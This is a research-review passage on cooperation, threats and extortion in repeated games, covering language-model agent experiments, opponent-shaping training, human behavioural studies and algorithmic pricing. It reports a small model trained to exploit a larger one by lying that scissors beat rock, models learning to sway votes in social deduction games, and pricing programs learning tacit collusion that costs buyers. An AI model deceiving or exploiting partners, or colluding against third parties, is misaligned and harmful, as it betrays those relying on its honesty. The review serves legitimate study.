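A high rate of cooperation in one game could come from either habit or calculation, so researchers have to vary the incentives to tell which. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes such a test in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a disaster. The test varies the risk of disaster, includes actions that are worse whatever the others do, and compares each model's choices with the exact best reply to fixed partners. Averages can also mislead. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of models can match the overall course of cooperation among people without matching how individuals behave.

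### Instructions and group size

An owner can override a model's tendencies with an instruction. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies in words, with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and then turn them into programs. In a public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's collective strategies cooperated 67% of the time and its selfish ones 9%. The figures were 68% and 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

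Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. Users compared payoffs with one another and tended to copy choices that had earned more. They played the public goods game, a collective-risk game in which everyone gets a benefit of 2 if at least half the group contributes, and a game with a shared resource. The next table shows the share of users who ended up with a collective attitude, and welfare on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible total payoff) to 100% (the highest).

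| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The large groups did badly in all three games, but they differed from the small ones in more than size. In the public goods game, the pot doubles and everyone shares it equally. In a group of 4, an agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.5, so it loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03 and loses about 0.97, although the group's total gain is the same. Agents in the larger groups therefore had a much stronger incentive to defect, as well as more partners. The agents also couldn't communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out a defector.

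In the collective-risk game, too much cooperation reduces welfare because further contributions achieve nothing once half the group has contributed. Even well-meaning agents therefore have to settle who will contribute and who won't. GPT-5.4 Mini's collective strategies cooperated 91% of the time in this game, and all three models produced the highest welfare when about half the group had selfish instructions.

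### Gossip and reputation

Reputation could sustain cooperation among agents that rarely meet twice. Suppose the neighbours in the helping game change partners every round, and each helps a new partner only if it has heard that the partner helped others. If news of an agent's help reaches its next partner with probability k, helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 3k. Helping is worthwhile if γk is at least 1/3. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* studies this mechanism with language models. Its agents write public messages of fewer than 150 words and label the tone of each, for example as praise, complaint or mockery.

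False gossip weakens the incentive to help. Suppose every message arrives but is wrong with probability e. Helping then raises the chance of a good report from e to 1 − e, so it adds only 3(1 − 2e) to the agent's expected payoff in the next round. If more than a third of messages are false, even a perfectly patient agent does better not to help. Agents whose interests partly conflict may have reasons to spread false reports, so cooperation through gossip depends on agents reporting honestly as well as helping. Language models can at least pass on detailed reports in ordinary language, which agents that only choose between two actions can't do.

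### Training models in the game

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether cooperative behavior persists through training. They used three games of ten rounds each. The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each agent knows how much both agents value every item.

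The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. The agents divide ten coins in each round. Each agent is privately dealt a different hand (rock, paper or scissors), and each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. An agent with rock can't tell whether its partner has paper or scissors, so it doesn't know who values the coins more. Each agent sends one message, and then both request a number of coins simultaneously. If they request more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. The program then reveals the hands and requests, so an agent can discover a lie and respond in later rounds.

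The agents earn the most in total if the one with the losing hand asks for nothing. The other then gets 100, and since the hands change at random, each averages 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, each averages 27.5. An agent that stops asking for coins when it has the losing hand gives up five coins worth 1 each. It has that hand half the time, so it loses 2.5 per round on average. Its partner gains five coins worth 10 each in those rounds, or 25 per round on average. Trust-and-Split is therefore a version of the helping game in which the partner gains ten times what the helper loses. The same calculation for Split No-Comm gives a loss of 14.2 and a gain of 59.2.

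Even so, ordinary reinforcement learning led models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play greedily in all three games. Each model trained against itself, and each copy learned only from its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with average rewards above the greedy level but lost that advantage. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly but still ask for all the coins. Impatience can't explain this. An agent with the losing hand gains 5 at once by asking for all the coins, but if its partner then stops helping permanently, it loses an average of 22.5 in every later round. In an endless game, that threat could sustain help at any discount factor above about 0.18, and the models trained with 0.96. Piche and colleagues also found no difference when they varied the number of rounds at random, which suggests that the fixed number wasn't the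 cause either.

Training also taught a small model to exploit a larger one. After about 50 training steps against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose parameters stayed fixed, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters began to earn more at the larger model's expense. One trick it learned was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and in the example that Piche and colleagues examined, its reasoning worked through the arithmetic but did not check for deception. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced similar exploitation after about 150 steps.

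The models tested are older or smaller and were set to low reasoning effort, so a stronger model might notice the lie. It could still have other weaknesses, because a fixed model can't learn from its losses while its opponent keeps looking for new tricks. Each run against GPT-OSS-120B took about 56 hours on one graphics processor, so many owners could afford to try.

### Helping after doing well

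To prevent greedy play, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method. The better-known method LOLA is impractical here because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. An action's advantage is how much better the rest of the game goes after it than in comparable games. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to A₁, the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ in round t with

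A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …],

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting most. If it is positive, training favours actions that benefit the other agent. If it is negative, training favours actions that harm the other agent.

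Suppose that in the second round of a game, helping has an advantage of −1 for the helper and 3 for its neighbour, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's advantage in the first round was 1, the neighbour's advantage gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.4. Helping then scores about 0.2, so the agent learns to help. If its first-round advantage was −1, helping scores about −2.2 and the agent learns to refuse. The agent learns to help only if the weight exceeds 1/3. The same threshold applies to an agent that cares about its neighbour, but here the weight depends on how the game has gone for the agent so far.

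The formula doesn't include the reason an agent did well, so a lucky hand could count as generous treatment. Piche and colleagues limit this problem by comparing only games with the same random events. In Trust-and-Split, average rewards were 41.3 with this comparison and 27.0 without it. A large β can also lead agents to do badly, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number, which increases the extra term. Piche and colleagues therefore chose the smallest β that reliably moved agents away from greedy play in each game.

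The next table gives each agent's average reward per round. The first row of results comes from three training runs and the others from eight.

| Game | Both greedy | Both cooperative | Two Advantage Alignment agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 2.96 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 127.5 | 109.8 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 | 41.6 |

When Piche and colleagues changed only β, setting it to zero, every run ended in greedy play, which is strong evidence that the extra term matters. Agents trained with the term stopped helping partners that took too much and resumed when those partners cooperated again. A new model trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it. Prompting an untrained model to follow tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

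The method is less reliable than the averages suggest. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46. In all three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, training broke down and the model produced malformed text, although Piche and colleagues hadn't adjusted the settings for it. Lee and colleagues had already failed to reproduce the method's published results in smaller games.

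Advantage Alignment also needs the other agent's rewards during training to calculate A₂, though the finished agent doesn't need them. A developer who trains both agents has this information, but two rival companies would have to share it, and each might gain by giving false figures. The self-play scores also don't show whether separately trained agents would cooperate. The task was easier than in Bach or Stravinsky, because in all three games the highest total reward also gives both agents equal average rewards, and the same behaviour meets different standards of fairness.

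### One model steering another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, a method for training one language model to influence what another learns. Both models were Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They play five episodes of 20 rounds, and the ordinary learner updates its parameters after each episode. The shaper receives a running count of past outcomes and updates only after all five episodes, so it can learn how its behaviour affects what its partner learns, as in the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues.

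The next table gives average payoffs per round after training. We subtracted 1 from the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, which makes the game identical to the helping game. In the version with a bonus, the shaper gets 3 more when both players help.

| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping game | 0.00 | 2.96 | -0.90 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | -0.99 |
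| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Helping game with bonus | 0.00 | 4.88 | 1.86 |

In the first three games, the shaper gained at the learner's expense. In the helping game, the shaper got more than it could have by rationing help to extort the learner. The learner got less than the 0 it could have guaranteed itself by always refusing, so its policy wasn't a best reply. It may have kept helping because it had almost stopped trying other actions, in which case more exploration might have led it to stop. In matching pennies, the learner could likewise have averaged 0 by playing at random, so a shaper can exploit a predictable learner even in pure conflict.

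In the stag hunt, the same method benefited both agents. Two ordinary learners ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs, but a learner paired with a shaper always learned to hunt the stag. The shaper also led the learner to cooperate in the helping game with a bonus, where two ordinary learners still refused to help each other. Whether a learner benefits from being steered therefore depends on the payoffs and on what the shaper's owner rewards.

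Of these training experiments, the result in Chicken comes closest to a threat. Early in training, the shaper began to yield much less often, which left the learner to choose between yielding for a payoff of 1 and crashing for −5. But the shaper didn't first state a condition and then decide whether to carry out the threat. Agents in Trust-and-Split could have made conditional threats in their messages, but the messages that Piche and colleagues describe contain honest reports and lies about whose hand wins.

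*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models through complete games such as Avalon, in which some players hide which side they are on. The models became especially good at inferring hidden roles and predicting decisions. They also learned to influence other players' votes when they were explicitly rewarded for doing so.

### Unfamiliar partners

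The Concordia contest tested how language-model agents dealt with unfamiliar agents, much as Melting Pot did for smaller learning agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents to the 2024 contest. All of them used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it, such as memory and instructions. In scenarios written in ordinary language, friends had to agree on a pub, merchants haggled over prices, workers considered a strike, villages negotiated an alliance, and contestants in a reality show played games such as Chicken.

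In the final test, agents faced variations they hadn't seen, sometimes as a minority among unfamiliar agents and sometimes as the majority. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to need. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

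This supports the claim that mixed motives call for many skills, but less strongly than it seems to, because teams also need coordination and sometimes persuasion, and the contest had no comparable scenarios of pure common interest or pure conflict. Scores were also low partly because the model sometimes lost track of the task. Several participants said that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the agents had adapted to those scenarios instead of learning to cooperate in general. Every agent used the same small model from 2024, so the contest provides little evidence about how well current models cooperate with strangers.

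### Famous games and the wording of prompts

A language model's training data may include thousands of discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so its cooperation could come from repeating what they recommend. Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and called the actions A and B, but a model might still recognise their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are also famous. A model is less likely to recognise Trust-and-Split, because the game was new. Ordinary training led to greedy play there too, and memorised discussions of a famous game can't explain that result.

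Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model cooperates at first. Garcia Segura and colleagues found pairs of action labels that made the same model start by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper exploited the learner in all three cases. But in Chicken without a shaper, the labels affected which agent won. When one ordinary learner received extra information about past rounds, it averaged 2.60 with one set of labels for its opponent and 1.00 with another. Testing only the first set would have made the extra information look like an advantage.

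Piche and colleagues also found that behaviour changed with the format in which they asked for an answer, and they settled on one format that worked. Choosing one format is reasonable when building a system, but results from a single format are weak evidence of how cooperative a model is in general. Results are more convincing when they hold across several wordings. Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude and found that the synonyms generally produced similar strategies.

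### Building kind agents

In its course, the Cooperative AI Foundation considers the objection that designers might avoid these problems by making every agent kind. It agrees that programs need not be as selfish as the players in game theory, but replies that owners have financial reasons to want agents that can also resist exploitation. It describes current language models as very accommodating and not very strategic, but sees good reasons to expect this to change.

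Trust-and-Split offers a test of that reply. Piche and colleagues trained kind agents by rewarding them for the combined payoff of both agents, and paired them with greedy agents and with Advantage Alignment agents.

| Row agent's average payoff | Against kind | Against greedy | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Greedy | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

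Two kind agents earn almost the maximum, and a greedy agent earns only 0.7 more with a kind partner than a kind agent does. Kindness therefore works well when one developer controls all the agents. But a greedy agent reduces its kind partner's payoff from 49.9 to 17.5. An owner who expects greedy partners does better with a greedy agent, so owners who can choose only between kind and greedy agents face a prisoner's dilemma.

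Rewarding an agent for both agents' total payoff can let its partner exploit it. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding their shaper this way, but in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperated and its partner defected.

Advantage Alignment gives owners a better option. In the table, Advantage Alignment and greed are each the best reply to themselves, so the owners' choice between them resembles a stag hunt. If all agents use one or the other, Advantage Alignment earns more than greed once about a tenth of partners use it. Some developers could therefore adopt it without waiting for everyone else, if the averages from these eight runs are reliable.

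A few reciprocating agents could also protect many kind ones. If nine partners in ten are kind and the tenth uses Advantage Alignment, a kind agent averages 48.6 and a greedy one 48.5, so greed no longer has an advantage. But an Advantage Alignment agent averages only 44.6 in that population, because it gets less from kind partners than they get from each other. Its owner would gain by switching to a kind agent, and if enough owners switched, greedy agents would again score higher than kind ones.

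## Experiments with people

People also learn while they play, and for more than sixty years experimenters have measured how they respond to help and threats. Unlike most simulated agents, people bring ideas about fairness to the game, get angry, and change their behaviour after a few rounds instead of thousands. We can use these experiments to test whether mixed motives cause trouble only for crude learning methods, and which human habits help, but not to predict what a program would do.

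### The trucking game

In 1960, Deutsch and Krauss had pairs of women play the owners of two trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016), each woman started with $4 and earned 60 cents per trip, minus 1 cent for every second it took. The short road had a stretch wide enough for only one truck, so if the trucks met there, one had to back up. Taking the long road avoided this but lost the player 10 cents per trip, which means the trip took 70 seconds.

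In one version of the game, only Acme had a gate, which could block Bolt on the short road. In another, both players had gates, and in a third, neither did. Pairs without gates soon learned to share the road, and on average each player made a profit. When only Acme had a gate, both players earned less than players without gates, although Acme lost less than Bolt. Both players did worst when both had gates. *The Face of Bargaining* reports that players also found it hardest to reach an agreement when both had gates and easiest when neither did.

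These results don't fit well with Kalai and Kalai's theory of threats. One of their conditions is that an agent never loses by having an extra action, but Acme did worse with a gate than players did without one. In their theory, equally strong threats cancel out and players still get the full benefit of cooperating, but in the experiment a second gate made matters worse. However, the theory assumes that players can sign binding agreements and pay each other, which the trucking game didn't provide for.

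Deutsch and Krauss had assumed that people in a conflict will use a threat if they have one, and that the target will see it as hostile and resist or threaten back. Ramsey (1974), in *Social Psychological Threat Research*, considered the results strong evidence for both assumptions. A standoff soon costs each player more than going first is worth. Suppose a clear trip on the short road takes 35 seconds, and letting the other truck go first adds 15 seconds. The player who goes first then earns 25 cents and the other earns 10, so going first is worth 15 cents. A standoff costs each player 1 cent per second, so if it lasts longer than 15 seconds, even the winner would have earned more by giving way immediately.

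Ramsey reports that when Deutsch and Krauss gave players more chances to communicate, the gates cancelled out any benefit. In later experiments, players bargained more successfully if the experimenters had taught them to make fair proposals, and talking helped more after a deadlock than before it.

### Threatening and carrying out threats

A closed gate is a poor test of threats because it warns Bolt, costs Bolt money, and lets Acme through first. So lower earnings in the games with gates could come from the blocking and not from the threat of it. In further studies of the trucking game, Shomer, Davis and Kelley (1966) separated making a threat from carrying it out. Open Textbooks cites their work, among other studies, in reporting that many players learned to deal with the conflict and earned more as the game went on.

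*Effects of credibility and magnitude of punishment on compliance to threats* describes an experiment in which a simulated partner sent messages to 90 students, threatening to take points from them in a modified prisoner's dilemma unless they did as it demanded. It carried out 10%, 50% or 90% of its threats, and the penalty was 5, 10 or 20 points. Students complied more often when the threats were more credible. A penalty of 20 points produced more compliance than the smaller ones, but 10 points worked no better than 5. Students who calculated their expected loss would have treated 10 points as twice as bad as 5, and would have cared more about the size of the penalty when it was more likely. The experiment found no such interaction between size and likelihood. A learner that maximises its average reward would probably respond differently, at least after enough practice.

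People also consider whether a threat is justified. Nichelini had participants play several blocks of prisoner's dilemma games with fictitious partners. A threat before the third block increased cooperation only if the participant knew that the partner had lost out in the second, and so could see the threat as an attempt to correct this. Ramsey reports that Deutsch later accepted that threats don't always do harm, because the target may see them as legitimate. The trucking game shows that the power to block can ruin an easy bargain, but it doesn't show that agents should never make threats.

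Anger can make a threat believable even when carrying it out hurts the player who made it. In Trade or Harm, player 1 loses 3 by carrying out its threat, and player 2 loses 7. Suppose a refusal makes player 1 angry enough to value each unit player 2 loses at w. Player 1 then prefers Harm if 7w is greater than 3, or w is above about 0.43. Kelley and Thibaut would say that anger has changed the effective matrix.

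Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, propose a model in which a person's anger depends on what they had expected, so messages can affect anger by changing expectations. The model implies that stating a threat can commit a person to carrying it out. They compared games in which one side could send messages with games without messages, and asked participants about their beliefs. The results supported the model. An artificial learner that pursues only its own reward lacks this kind of commitment. A designer could build it in, as Tang and colleagues did with automatic fines, but would also have to decide when the program should respond as an angry person would.

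### Paying to punish

In simulated worlds, selfish agents stopped using their punishment beam before others could learn from being punished. People are more willing to punish at their own expense. The usual test is a public goods game in the style of Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which participants see what the others contributed and can then give up some of their own earnings to reduce someone else's.

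Scientific American's *Threat of Punishment Is Key to Cooperation* reports on an experiment in which people could choose between a group with punishment and one without. Contributions soon collapsed in the group without punishment, and almost everyone eventually moved to the other. There, the threat of punishment kept contributions high enough for individuals to earn more overall, even though punishing cost money. People who had contributed little before began to punish others as soon as they arrived, before they could have learned from any rewards of punishing in the new group. They may have been following the group's norm, which an untrained program doesn't recognise.

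Punishment can increase cooperation and still leave a group poorer. Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2010), in *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*, describe this as the usual result in the short run. Suppose each neighbour in the helping game could pay 1 to take 3 from the other. A single punishment would destroy 4, as much as the two neighbours together gain from a round of mutual help. They would break even if the punishment led to one extra round of mutual help, and would gain 4 from each round after that. Short experiments may therefore make punishment look worse than it would be in a long relationship.

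The benefits may also go to someone other than the punisher. Anna Dreber and colleagues found in 2008 that the people who punished most tended to earn the least. This is a good reason to doubt that a program rewarded only for its own earnings would learn to punish as people do. It doesn't prove that punishing lowered people's earnings, because those whose partners often defected had more reason to punish and would have earned less anyway.

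Some participants punish those who cooperate, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. In the five-agent public goods game from the section on independent learners, an agent does better by contributing if each of the other agents fines non-contributors more than 0.1. If a quarter of the fines fall on contributors, the fine has to be twice as large. A learner that can't tell why others fined it might also take longer to learn what they want.

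How a group punishes seems to matter, as well as how much it takes away. *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation* (2006) reports that punishment no longer harmed cooperation in a public goods game when it took place in public, and suggests that this is because public punishment promotes social norms. Public fines would have the same effect among programs only if the programs learned from fines imposed on others.

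### Refusing an extorter

The best reply to an extorter that rations its help is to help every time, so such an extorter is a good test of whether people simply maximise their earnings. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of four programs. They didn't tell the students how long the game would last or that the other player was a program. The ranges in the table depend on what the program did in the previous round.

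| Program | Cooperates after student cooperates | Cooperates after student defects | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extorter | 54–69% | never | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extorter | 79–86% | never | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | always | 8–15% | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | always | 18–36% | 23.7 cents |

The strong extorter is much like the one in the section on threats, which returned help with probability 0.6. Against each of the four programs, a student would have earned the most on average by cooperating in every round. But students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs and in only 34.2% with the extorters. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter refused to cooperate, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

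Both extorters earned more than their partners, as the theory predicts. Students facing the strong extorter earned only about 12.8 cents per round. But the generous programs, which let their partners out-earn them, earned over 18% more than the extorters. Stewart and Plotkin's argument for generosity relied on extorters playing each other in a large population. Here the programs never played each other, and the generous ones earned more because people refused to go along with extortion.

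The refusals also cost the students money. When a student cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extorter, the extorter lost 2.9 cents per round and the student lost 1.1. At that rate, a student who cooperated a third of the time gave up roughly 7 cents per round compared with always cooperating. Press and Dyson had pointed out that such a refusal makes sense if it might persuade the extorter to offer better terms. The programs in this experiment had fixed strategies, so refusing couldn't change them, but the students had no way of knowing that.

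Hilbe and colleagues suggest that the students cared about fairness, and more than half of the students said that equality had influenced their decisions. Slow learning alone is a less likely explanation, since the generous programs were just as complicated and gave similar incentives to cooperate. However, much of the difference could come from a simpler habit of responding to the program's last move. Across all the games, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Someone who always responded at these rates would, in the long run, cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extorters and 63% with the generous programs. That gap is about three-quarters of the one Hilbe and colleagues found, and it could arise without anyone noticing the extortion. The calculation is only suggestive, because the rates combine students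 who faced different programs.

Either way, the students resisted extortion because they refused to treat the program's strategy as a fixed environment and maximise their earnings in it. An independent learner does treat it that way, so with enough rounds it would give in. People's resistance to extortion is therefore not good evidence that artificial learners would resist it. A program that copied the students' response rates would be harder to extort, but it would earn less than it could from any partner whose terms really were fixed.

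### People who extort each other

People also try extortion themselves. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that participants in repeated social dilemmas tried to get more than their partners, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

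Unequal power makes extortion more profitable. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* compared two groups of stronger players: 13 extorters, who cooperated less than their partners, and 16 who didn't. The extorters cooperated in 37.1% of rounds and their partners in 59.2%. The extorters averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while in the other pairs both players averaged 22.1. Extorters thus earned 5 cents more than the other stronger players and their partners earned 6 cents less than the other partners, so extortion mostly moved money from one player to the other rather than reducing the total. The players chose for themselves whether to extort, so some of the difference may come from whom they happened to play. Still, the result qualifies the experiment with the students, in which extortion wasn't profitable.

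Owners can make extortion worse by rewarding it. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which people played each other for 49 rounds, some of them with the prospect of a €10 bonus for being competitive. Extorters earned less from the game than generous players did, and came out ahead only because of the bonus. Their partners often gave up earnings by refusing to cooperate, but the extorters didn't become more cooperative. Such a bonus turns a mixed-motive game partly into a contest, much as the helping game changes when an agent cares only about its lead. This probably carries over to programs, because it depends on what the players are rewarded for and not on anger or norms. A company that rewards its bargaining program for beating rivals could expect the program to keep extorting even when others refuse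 to cooperate.

### People paired with a learning program

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, wanted a program that could cooperate with people and other programs in many kinds of game. They first compared 25 existing algorithms across two-by-two games, in matches lasting 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, such as average payoff and worst result. S++ had the best average rank, 1.2. A generous form of tit-for-tat, which does well in the prisoner's dilemma, averaged 15.3. Three algorithms that minimise regret, the principle behind the best poker programs, averaged between 17.2 and 19.2, and random play averaged 24.4.

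This supports the claim that mixed motives make cooperation a more general problem, because neither reciprocity nor a method that excels in pure conflict was enough across the games. It is weaker evidence that the skills for cooperation and for pure conflict have nothing in common, because S++ includes the cautious strategy that guarantees the highest possible minimum payoff, which is the right way to play a two-player zero-sum game.

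S++ works by choosing among strategies that it calculates from the payoffs. Some aim for a particular bargain and punish departures from it, some go along with a bargain without punishing, and one learns from the partner's behaviour. S++ also has an aspiration level, the average payoff it thinks it can get. It considers only strategies that could reach this level, follows one of them for m rounds, and then replaces its aspiration α with

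λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R,

where R is its average payoff over those rounds and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly it adjusts.

Suppose S++ plays the helping game with an aspiration of 2.5, λ = 0.9 and m = 5. It would consider a lopsided bargain, which is worth 2.6 to it, but not mutual help, which is worth 2. If its neighbour refuses the lopsided bargain and S++ gets 0 for five rounds, its aspiration falls to about 1.5, and it will then consider mutual help. Crandall and colleagues saw the same pattern when two copies of S++ played Chicken: each first tried to bully the other, then settled for a fair bargain when that failed.

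Two copies of S++ cooperated well with each other, but S++ and a person reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds across four games. People paired with each other did no better at cooperating consistently. Crandall and colleagues therefore added cheap talk, which consists of non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The new version, S#, announces what it plans to do and favors strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. Without messages, it is identical to S++.

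Three studies tested S# with a total of 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a program. When players could exchange messages, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation doubled, both between people and between people and S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. Pairs of S# did better than pairs of people or mixed pairs. Even without messages, pairs of S# cooperated about as often as pairs of people did with messages.

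Selfish calculation does not fully explain why people had trouble cooperating with each other. Many abandoned cooperation after establishing it, which almost always reduced their own payoff, and a sizable minority broke promises. S# seldom did either. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had maintained cooperation and kept promises as reliably as S# did, with everything else unchanged, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#. In these games, copies of a learning program cooperated with each other more than people did, which counts against the idea that mixed motives are especially hard for machines. But S# had access to both players' payoffs, and two copies of the same program cooperate more easily than two programs from different designers.

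Messages helped here, whereas more opportunity to talk didn't help players who had gates in the trucking game. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, while people sent more praise. One difference from the trucking game is that S#'s threats could accompany a specific proposal, and S# usually did what it had announced. That fits the finding that truckers did better after learning to make fair proposals, though comparing talk with silence can't show which kinds of message helped.

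Cheap talk also helped in a more complicated game, in which two players take turns choosing from nine blocks until each has three. They do best by alternating who collects the most valuable set. An early version of S#, which couldn't respond to messages, earned substantially more with people when it could send them. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* later used S# to control a robot that played a block game with people for only 15 rounds. Most of the learning agents in simulations couldn't learn anything useful in so few rounds, but S# can adapt quickly because it starts with complete strategies and only has to learn which one suits its partner.

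Language models also begin with ready-made strategies, and can discuss a bargain in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of messages. But S#'s messages are honest by design, because they describe the strategy it has selected. A language model trained only on its own reward has no such link between what it says and what it does. The Qwen model, for example, learned to exploit its partner by claiming that scissors beat rock. People who have learned to trust programs like S# might be easy targets for such a model.

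## Learning systems in real markets and networks

Researchers choose the payoffs in an experiment, but when learning programs interact in a real market or on the internet, their owners set the payoffs, and outsiders can usually see only what the programs do. Pricing is the best-documented case, because sellers have to show their prices to buyers. Cooperation can be harmful in this case, because sellers who cooperate can raise prices for buyers, who aren't players in the game.

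### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers of similar products, each with its own pricing program. A unit costs 1 to make. If each seller charges what is best for it given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. The next table gives the sellers' profits per period at these two prices. We calculated the profits from the study's demand formula and multiplied them by 100.

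| Pricing game | High price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| High price | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| Competitive price | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma much like the helping game. On average, charging the high price lowers a seller's own profit by about 7 and raises its rival's by about 18. But the table leaves out the buyers, who lose about 39, by the usual measure for this demand formula, when both sellers move from the competitive price to the high one. The sellers together gain about 23.

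Each program can choose among 15 prices and remembers both sellers' prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It uses Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of long-run profit for every price in every situation. After each period, the program replaces the estimate for the price it has just charged with

(1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate in the new situation).

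In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor γ was 0.95. Suppose a program's estimate for undercutting its rival is 600, and undercutting earns 41 at once but leads to a price war in which the best estimate is 500. The new estimate is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 500), or about 587, so it falls even though the undercut was profitable at first. The programs are independent learners, but because the situation includes the rival's last price, they can learn that a low price in one period tends to bring low prices in the next. They also try random prices, at a rate that falls slowly and is still about 14% after 500,000 periods.

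Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs, nearly all of them until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they couldn't exchange messages. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the sellers averaged 85%, or about 32 in the units of the table. The average stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

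Calvano and colleagues investigated why neither seller undercut the other by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period, then letting both follow their learned strategies again. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that had cut its price lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting.

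On this reading, threats keep prices high. Under the folk theorem, patient players with memory can sustain such arrangements, and the simulated sellers largely stopped colluding when they lacked either patience or memory. When sellers were less patient (γ = 0.35), the average profit gain fell from 85% to 16%. It was also small for sellers without memory.

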